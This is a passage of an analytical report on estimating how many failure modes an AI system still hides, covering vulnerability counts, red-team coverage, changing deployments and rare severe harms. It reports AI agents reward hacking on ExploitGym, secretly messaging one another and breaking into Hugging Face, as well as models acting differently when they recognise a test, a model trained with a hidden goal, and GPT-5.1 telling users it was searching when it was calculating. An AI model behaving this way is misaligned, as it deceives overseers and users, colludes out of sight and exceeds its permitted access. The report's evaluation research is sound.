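In June 2026, 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, published about 1,550 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts this at more than three times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement. It first reported more than 3.5 times, but lowered the figure because late revisions had raised the earlier record from about 440 to about 490. July's total was about 2,500.

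Part of the rise must come from people searching harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that interest in finding bugs probably grew along with the ability to find them. Changes in reporting also affect the counts. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), counts jump in 2024 partly because Linux began issuing its own vulnerability records that February, including records for thousands of routine fixes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the security association FIRST found the 2026 count running more than 46% above its original forecast and cited both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

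The best attempt to isolate the effect of Mythos Preview is Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which compares 13 large US firms that had access to the model with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 vulnerabilities per firm per month.

The timing suggests that the firms were not just publishing old reports they had held back, since the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that the firms' own staff found rose from about four per firm per month to 32. The model also found flaws such as missing permission checks, which nobody can spot without understanding what the software is supposed to do. These rose about as much as memory errors, which a program can confirm automatically by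 watching for a crash.

Other large firms outside China also disclosed more during 2026, and Mosk estimates the effect at only about 40% when he compares against them through May. He also observes only the flaws that firms publish, not all the flaws that exist, and he compares firms with Mythos to firms with other AI tools. His study is good evidence that a stronger searcher finds more, but it can't show whether that searcher finds flaws that more effort would still have missed. A model that does in hours what took a specialist weeks might only be finding what enough specialists would have found.

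An experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to holding effort constant. They ran several models once each on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds and only one of a more serious kind. Mythos Preview caused 595 of the two mildest kinds and a handful of worse ones, and took full control of the program in ten cases. The developer was testing its own product, and one model's run may have used more computing than another's. But a tester who stopped when Opus 4.6 no longer found new crashes would have missed the ten worst cases.

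Mosk's data also include a misleading slowdown in discovery. He estimates that an outside researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Mosk attributes this to researchers moving to code that the model had not searched. A firm that judged its software by such a researcher's reports would have seen discovery slow by more than half while its total disclosures were doubling.

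### Sparse or dense

Security researchers who think vulnerabilities are sparse expect a strong new search to produce a burst of discoveries and then a decline, as fewer vulnerabilities remain to be found. If vulnerabilities are dense, discoveries should continue as long as somebody pays for the search.

According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, Spring and Illari argue from the theory of computation that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice". Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never crashing. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever certify all software as free of flaws. But it doesn't show that any particular program has many flaws, because a procedure that fails on some programs may work on that one.

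The monthly figures aren't enough to settle the dispute yet. Across all reporting organisations, Epoch AI's table shows about 1,700 high and critical vulnerabilities in October 2025, 4,100 in June 2026 and 8,500 in October 2026. If the pool were running out, the count should eventually fall, and by October it had not. But publication lags discovery, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, and outside researchers moved to fresh code, so totals can keep rising even if each program has few vulnerabilities left to find. Lbath and colleagues still call depletion an open question.

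A direct test would hold the program and the finder fixed. Testers would run Mythos Preview a thousand times on one release of OpenBSD, fix what it found, run it a thousand times more and compare the two yields. If the second yield were close to zero, few bugs that the model can find would remain. Testers would need a different finder to learn about the rest, because this search is limited. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, started with the files that the model judged most likely to contain bugs, and had the model filter out minor problems that affect one user in a million.

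There is some evidence that the newly reachable flaws have mattered less to attackers than their number suggests. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of its 442 vulnerabilities. In Mosk's comparison with other large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change as disclosures rose, so the share exploited fell. He interprets this as defenders finding flaws before attackers did. The extra flaws may instead have been harder to use, but disclosures with a high potential impact grew most, which favours his reading. Catalogues of exploited flaws include only attacks that somebody has noticed.

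### Where red teams look

AI testers have the same problem, although the evidence is much thinner. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that red-teamers who are free to choose their own attacks may focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, particularly if their pay depends on finding harm. They add that hiring more attackers doesn't guarantee better coverage, because they may try the same things. They offer this as a likely explanation for uneven coverage but didn't measure it.

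Anthropic's red-teamers mostly asked for help with malicious acts, explicit stories and crime. At the DEFCON hacking conference, the leading topics were the model's training, passwords and personal data. Besides advice and software, the red teams almost entirely missed another topic that users flagged, conversations in which the system dodged the question or could not answer. Users supplied 168 of the 170 dialogues on this topic. A red team looking for harmful answers has little reason to record a useless one, so its discovery curve could level off without ever including this failure mode.

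Instructions can move a search into neglected areas. Weidinger and colleagues gave each of their 225 red-teamers a randomly generated assignment with a rule to break, a level of aggression, a type of use and sometimes a demographic group to target. The resulting dialogues were less clustered than those of the two open-ended exercises. But the most common topics, gender stereotypes and racism, followed from the instructions, so this kind of search reaches the areas its designers thought to include.

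### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image library, an AI system can behave differently because it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information the user needs. In tests, the rate for one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

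The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they removed it. The researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of testing explained part of the improvement. The study measured behaviour in constructed scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the models act covertly in ordinary use. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

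The effect of test recognition on a discovery curve depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. Suppose a failure would occur in one real session in 100, and the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers will see the failure in only one session in 1,000, so they can still find it but need ten times as many sessions. If the model recognises every test of a certain design, testers will never see the failure with that design, however many tests they run.

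Tests can also provoke failures that ordinary use would not. Epoch AI recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Few customers would have set a task that gave the models a reason to break in.

### Measuring reach

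Lbath and colleagues rate AI vulnerability finders by the share of their reports that prove correct, because nobody knows how many flaws the finders miss in real software. Measuring what a search misses requires knowing what was there to find, and one way to know is to plant the failures.

Suppose the company's engineers train 20 failure modes into a copy of the agent, and testers who don't know the list find 16. If the testers find natural failure modes equally well, the 60 they have found are 80% of an estimated total of 75. This is capture–recapture with the engineers as one of the teams, so it has the same weakness. If the planted modes are easier to find than natural ones, the search will look more complete than it is.

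The breakdown is more useful than the total. If all 16 modes that the testers found appear in short chats, and the four they missed appear only in long conversations, the company's search probably has a gap in long conversations. The figure of 75 then can't be used to estimate how many natural modes occur there. Four misses are weak evidence, though, because a search that finds each such mode half the time would miss all four about once in 16 attempts.

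In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects for AI systems to find. Lbath and colleagues count the results as benchmark evidence, separate from discoveries in real software. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams investigate it without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data identified the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. One planted goal is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that testers' access can matter as much as the time they spend.

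A developer can also try a different method where discovery has stopped. If testers have found nothing new in short English chats for a month, the developer could hire people who speak other languages, run an automated attacker, or have engineers read the agent's logs. The developer would then count how many of the first 50 failures found this way fit none of the existing modes. If almost all of them fit an existing mode, the two methods agree, which is much better evidence that few modes remain undiscovered than a longer run of the old method would be.

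Customers' own reports provide the most direct check on the failures customers meet. Weidinger and colleagues made a similar comparison with dialogues that users flagged, although they matched topics and not failure modes. The company could take 200 failures reported by customers and have analysts sort them using only the list of modes from testing. If 30 fit nothing on the list, the probability that a customer-reported failure is of a kind the testers missed is about 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the testers' singletons implied 1.8%, the difference would be far too large to be sampling error and would point to modes that customers meet and testers rarely or never do. This check would still miss failures that customers don't notice, so the company would also need experts to read a random sample of sessions in which nobody complained.

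## When the AI system or its use changes

A fair sample of customers' failures from one quarter can be a poor guide to the next, because the developer may have changed the agent in between. Under Premise D, the system and its use stay the same, and the pool of undiscovered failure modes is closed, meaning that no modes are added during the search. Updates, new tools, new customers and new kinds of work can all add modes, which makes the pool open.

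### A pool that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, argues that continuously updated software is an open pool. He models AI-assisted searches for security flaws, and his balance equation for one system is:

change in undiscovered flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

The last term covers flaws that disappear before anybody finds them, for instance when engineers retire the code that contained them. He assumes the number of flaws discovered is proportional to both the number still hidden and the intensity of the search.

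Suppose the company's agent has 40 undiscovered failure modes, and its testers find a tenth of them each month. Updates add five modes a month, and removing old features eliminates one. The testers find four, so 40 + 5 − 4 − 1 = 40 modes remain undiscovered at the end of the month. At these rates, the testers could find four modes a month for years without reducing that number.

Searching harder only temporarily raises the number of failure modes found each month. If the company doubles its testing and finds a fifth of the hidden modes each month, it finds eight in the first month. As the number of hidden modes then falls towards 20, monthly discoveries fall towards four. In the long run, however hard the company searches, the number of modes found each month equals the number updates add, minus any removed before they are found.

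Discovery can also slow while the number of undiscovered modes grows. Suppose the agent starts with the same 40 modes, modes leave the pool only when testers find them, and each month's update adds four that are harder to find. Each month, testers find 10% of the remaining original modes but only 2% of the remaining newer ones.

| Month | Modes found that month | Modes hidden at the end of the month |
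|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 54 |
| 24 | 1.8 | 80 |

After two years, discovery has slowed by more than half and the agent has twice as many hidden failure modes as when it started.

The best evidence that changes to a system keep adding undiscovered failures comes from conventional software. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, studied about 23,000 bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in open-source projects. A newly added project usually produced two or three bug reports a day at first, then three or four a week from then on. Recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs, and that share rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, which covers 878 projects, also reports a high early detection rate and attributes it to bugs that existed before testing began.

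### What fixes the list of possible failures

Arbuzov and colleagues' logarithmic limit on discovery applies only within a fixed deployment, which they define by eight conditions. One condition is the period over which the other seven stay the same. For each of those seven, the table gives a change that could add failure modes to the company's agent.

| Condition | Example of a change |
|---|---|
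| Tasks | Customers who used to ask for bookings start asking for legal letters |
| Formats of input and output | The agent starts sending requests to a payment program |
| Users | The company begins selling to schools |
| Source of knowledge | The agent searches the web instead of the company's manuals |
| Standard for an acceptable answer | Reviewers start to reject claims without a source |
| Rules and safety limits | The agent may issue refunds without approval |
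| Length of work | Tasks run overnight instead of for ten minutes |

When the AI system or its use changes enough to alter which failures can occur, the constants in the logarithmic rule may all change at once. Remedies chosen for the old deployment will then cover too few of the failures in the new one.

The list does not include the model itself. Arbuzov and colleagues think the catalogue of failures is stable across models, citing ErrorAtlas and a study that found very similar mixes of failures in ten reasoning models. ErrorAtlas is weak support because its sorting step does not allow new categories.

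Tools also have no separate entry, although a new tool usually changes the formats and often the rules. If the company connects its agent to a payment program, the agent can refund the wrong customer, or refund the right one twice because the first confirmation arrived late. Neither failure could have appeared in the 1,000 reports from before the connection.

A longer task also makes a failure more likely when it requires two things to go wrong in the same session. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening at every step. In a ten-step session, both happen about once in 10,000 sessions, so the company's 200,000 sessions would produce about 20 cases. In a session of 1,000 steps, both happen 40% of the time. A team that had only run sessions of two or three steps would probably never have seen this failure.

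### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry it had carried out with Redwood Research.

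OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route the test's designers did not intend. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, though the designers didn't intend this, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

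The two accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts, which its investigators had to read largely with the help of unreliable AI agents. Both accounts describe reward hacking by a large group of agents that were supposed to be working alone.

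A record of an early chatbot's failures could not have included an attack by cooperating agents, because the chatbot only received a question and returned text. It could not leave messages in a shared store, run commands or try one approach after another over a long task, and it had no automated scorer to deceive. Even with a million reports, Turing's method could have accurately estimated the chance that the next chat failure would be of a new kind and still given no information about attacks by cooperating agents.

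Conditions also changed within OpenAI's own laboratory. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had probed the computers around them more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. New failure modes can therefore arise during training, before the developer has released anything.

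Safeguards and instructions also mattered. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later preliminary experiments, it found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A company that counted failures in only one of these settings would get a poor estimate for the other.

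### Which parts were already on record

OpenAI traces reward hacking to its own work a decade earlier. Agents had also left their test environments before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 cases in which developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

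OpenAI's logs contained earlier events of nearly the same kind. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these as warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the messages. In early July it blocked the routes the agents had used, but within days they found another way to leave messages.

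In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when she joined METR's inquiry, including the number of agents, how much they communicated and their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the others. She recalls that six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. Other people may have predicted such an attack.

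The incident would not have added a new failure mode to a catalogue that already had a heading for reward hacking. If the catalogue gave "agents meant to be separate cooperate to cheat" its own label, the incident would have raised the curve by one, and the first event under that label would date from May.

### What carries over to a new version

A defender of premise D can reply that most of a system's weaknesses survive an update, so an old record is still a good guide. Reasonable evidence supports this when the model changes but its use does not.

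Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failures from 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 into eight types. In one, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer 2,000 of the users' questions. The newer models failed much less often, but the mix of failure types was very similar.

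Because the questions stayed the same, this test isolates the effect of changing the model, but it cannot detect failures that come from new uses. It covers only single questions and answers, and Potts and Sudhof had drawn up the eight types from the old conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting. Potts and Sudhof think it could reliably spot the old chatbots' failures because it was far more capable than those chatbots, but it did not have that advantage when it judged its own answers or GPT-5.4's. It may therefore have missed some of the newer models' failures, which would make the fall in failures look larger than it was.

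*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a narrower update to a model that carries out tasks in many steps. Only one of nine failure modes, repeating steps, clearly became rarer. Changes in the other eight were no larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

Some failures persist after a model is replaced because their cause lies outside it. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) compares Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5 on repairs to real software. About a quarter of each model's failures arose when it ran into constraints of the test environment, which the study attributes to the environment's rigidity. A company that replaced one of these models with another would probably still see those failures. At other stages of the repair, the models failed in different ways.

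Other evidence shows that updates can add failures. *Prompt Migration* (2025) studies Tursio, a business search application whose prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, so every failure was new. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines problems reported by users of open models. Crashes made up 146 of 245 reports for the first version of Qwen. Reports about later versions shifted towards wrong behaviour, and the growing use of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and computing power, introduced its own class of failures.

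None of these studies counts how many individual failure modes survive from one version to the next. If 55 of the company's 60 known modes reappeared after an update, that would be good evidence that most of the undiscovered modes had survived too, but it wouldn't show how many new ones the update had added.

### Keeping an estimate valid

The company can make premise D roughly true by resetting every tally to zero at each release while keeping its list of 60 modes. It then wants the chance that the next report shows a mode that is neither on the old list nor in the new record, so when it applies Turing's method, it should count only the singletons that are not on the old list. The derivation adds up contributions mode by mode, so it also works for part of the pool, provided that the company fixed the list before it collected the new reports.

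Suppose the first 250 reports after a release contain 14 singletons, three of which are not on the list of known modes. Counting all 14 gives an estimate of 5.6% for the chance that the next report shows a mode not yet seen since the release, but most of that is the chance of seeing an old mode that hasn't yet reappeared. Counting only the three unlisted modes gives 1.2%, with a standard error of at least 0.7 percentage points.

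At 50 failures a day, collecting 250 reports takes five days. If every report since the release fits the old list, the company needs about 300 of them, or six days' worth, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of failures are off the list. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reports, or two months' worth, and a company that updates its agent monthly will have replaced the version by then.

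An open-pool model lets the company keep using its old data. The company fits the balance equation to its whole record, with one figure for how fast updates add modes and another for how easily testers find them. But pools of very different sizes may fit the same record. Four discoveries a month could come from a pool of 40 modes, of which testers find a tenth each month, or from a pool of 400, of which they find a hundredth. To tell these apart, the company could double its testing and see how quickly the extra discoveries decline. Over six months it would expect to find about 39 modes in the first case and 47 in the second. Random variation in such counts is about six or seven, so six months of doubled testing would barely distinguish a pool of 40 from a pool of 400.

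Faghani suggests separately estimating the rate at which new defects enter the system, based on how often its developers release updates, how often the outside components it depends on change, and how many defects followed past releases. His results come from simulations with invented values, and he recommends calibrating the model on real records.

For an AI agent, the company can measure part of the inflow by keeping the previous version and rerunning each newly found failure on it. If the old version fails in the same way, the mode existed before the update; otherwise, the update probably introduced it. Because models vary from one attempt to the next, one rerun without the failure is weak evidence that the old version lacked it. For a failure that occurs once in 20 attempts, the company needs about 60 attempts without it to be 95% confident that the old version didn't have it. Checking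 twelve new modes in a quarter would therefore take up to 720 reruns, which is much less work than collecting two months of fresh reports. Reruns can only date modes already found, though, and the hidden ones may be mostly newer, as in the example where the pool doubles.

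## Rare failures with severe consequences

A small number of undiscovered failure modes is reassuring only if they are no more severe than the known ones (premise E). If premise E is false, a single undiscovered mode could do more harm than all 60 known modes combined.

The harm that the company should expect from undiscovered modes, per future failure, is:

expected remaining harm = sum of *p* × *s* over all undiscovered modes

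For each failure mode, *p* is its share of all failures and *s* is the average harm per failure, measured in money or any other unit that adds up. The discovery probability and the discovery curve do not depend on *s*, so two systems with identical curves can differ in expected harm by any amount.

Turing's method can also account for severity, because its derivation adds up a contribution from each mode, and each contribution can be multiplied by the mode's severity. The estimate becomes the total severity of the singletons divided by the number of reports. Suppose 15 of the company's 18 singletons cost $100 per event and the other three cost $20,000 each. The total is $61,500, or about $61 per failure. At 50 failures a day, the company should expect new kinds of failure to cost about $3,000 a day.

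The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong for any one record. Suppose one failure in 100,000 comes from a mode in which the agent deletes a large customer's database, at a cost of $10 million each time. That mode adds $100 to the expected cost of each failure, which is more than the whole estimate. A record of 1,000 reports has a 99% chance of missing the mode, and the estimate then leaves out the entire $100. The other 1% of the time, the mode is a singleton and raises the estimate by $10,000.

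The mode would occur about ten times in a million failures. The company would take 55 years to have a million failures, but a service with a hundred times its traffic would take less than seven months. The mode adds only 0.001 percentage points to a discovery probability whose standard error is 0.6 points, so its effect is too small to detect. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound doesn't help either, because it relies on very rare faults adding little to the failure rate, and such faults can still add a great deal to the harm.

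### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Conventional software contains many faults this rare. In a 1984 paper in IBM's research journal, E. N. Adams studied when users should install repairs for defects that haven't yet caused them trouble. He modeled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites his data on large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running time.

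A single user would almost certainly never encounter one of these faults, but if 10,000 customers ran the software around the clock, each fault would cause about two errors a year among them.

Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a fairly small number of defects that caused problems often and were found early. He advised the typical user to leave most later-found defects alone until they caused a problem, partly because a repair can introduce new errors. This is good evidence for part of the argument from slowing, since late discoveries tend to matter less if every problem is equally bad. But Adams measured the benefit of a repair by the number of problems it would prevent, so a defect that destroyed a year of accounts one time would count for less than one that misprinted a date twice.

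### How long a test has to run

Some industries set very low limits on the rate of severe failures. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They calculate that if a system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

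They then ask what a perfect test would prove. Suppose a system has run for a time *T* without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is:

*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would therefore need to have already seen a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. The company's 200,000 sessions took 20 days. If the agent deleted no databases in that time, the company has even odds of another 20 days without a deletion and about a 5% chance of a full year without one.

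An observer with good reasons to trust the system can claim more than testing alone supports, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. For example, an observer who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have believed nearly that before testing began.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches the same conclusion from how long testing would take. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

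Repairing faults as testers find them doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to data from six experimental programs and extended it until the failure rate met the target. Finding the last bug needed to reach that target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini show quickly diminishing returns in data from a military command system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

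Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. Some uses of AI come closer to this exception than aircraft controls do, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than producing it. If an agent spends an hour editing files, a reviewer could need more than an hour to check the edits.

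### What a clean result is worth

Developers of AI systems often report that a model gave no harmful answers to a set of test prompts. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to zero means it is strong evidence of safety.

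Suppose an unsafe system gives a harmful answer to one test prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable system to one in 2,000. Testers send 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench collection, and get no harmful answers. The unsafe system would pass this test 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe would now put that chance at 44%.

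The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

A modest standard of evidence would be a ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds that the system is unsafe. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, the number of clean prompts needed to meet this standard is about:

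1.4 ÷ unsafe rate

That is roughly 1,400 prompts for a rate of one in 1,000. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials, so the lowest rate that a clean result can address is about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer who could generate and grade ten million prompts would lower this limit a hundredfold.

The prompts must also be independent. Test collections often contain many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same family, they would provide only about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

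More severe harms require stronger evidence of safety. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should require a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes about 9,200 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is one in 1,000, and about 921,000 if it is one in 100,000. Harms that are both severe and rare are therefore the hardest to rule out.

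### Searches that need fewer trials

A clean result from ordinary prompts is weak evidence about a rare harm because unsafe and acceptable systems both nearly always pass. An expert red team may do better. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 10% ÷ 90%, or 0.11. If unsafe systems fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence. Three failed campaigns would bring the ratio below the regulator's standard of 0.01.

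When a team fails to break a system, the gap between its success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems matters more than the rates themselves. A team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones fails against 10% and 15% respectively. Despite its high success rates, its failure is only weak evidence that a system is acceptable, with a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Developers who publish only an attack success rate leave out half of what a reader needs to interpret a failure.

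These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate the 90%, a developer needs a reference system known to have the fault, such as a copy with a planted failure mode. The 10% is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. If the real system detects the test but the reference system did not, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

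### Forecasting a rare behaviour

Testers can learn something from a test without failures if they measure how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a given query shows the behaviour being tested for. Testers can estimate it by asking the same query many times, or by calculating the probability that the model produces a particular harmful sentence.

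The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use a three-step method to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and keep the ten largest.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

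On this line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000 queries. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to about 2.7, among 10,000 queries, and to about 1.8 among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the first 1,000.

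Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that a model wrote to get instructions out of other models, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

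The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten over all settings, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

The method requires the test queries and the real ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool, but they acknowledge that real attackers adapt and users find new uses for models. They also tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, whereas a developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones would need to forecast over six.

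### Follow-up studies in 2026

Forecasts did worse in a later test on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a forecast extrapolated from the highest test scores can miss a rare kind of dangerous prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then come from ordinary prompts, so a line fitted to them doesn't predict the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the squared error by factors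 of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but typically only by a factor of about three on toxic prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which estimates from 30% of a set of harmful queries reliably predicted the worst risk in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, split at random. Almost every query would have had paraphrases in both parts, so the test couldn't show how well the estimates predict risk when real users ask something new.

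Testers can also work towards a rare failure in stages instead of extrapolating. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start from random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour that one random prompt in 10,000 would cause. The method estimated the probability of very long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Unlike ordinary red teaming, it finds extreme failures and also estimates how likely they are. But its prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often customers would see the behaviour.

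All of these methods require somebody to name the behaviour first, because the testers need a way to score each answer for it. The methods can estimate how rare a known failure mode is, even if it has never occurred in testing, but they can't estimate anything about a mode nobody has thought of, including the harm it could cause.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that can find unnamed behaviours by running a new model on realistic conversations before its release. According to AlgeriaTech, this uncovered a behaviour in GPT-5.1 that the team called "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and told users it was searching. AlgeriaTech also reports that the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that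 handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur thousands of times daily.

### Whether severe modes are rarer

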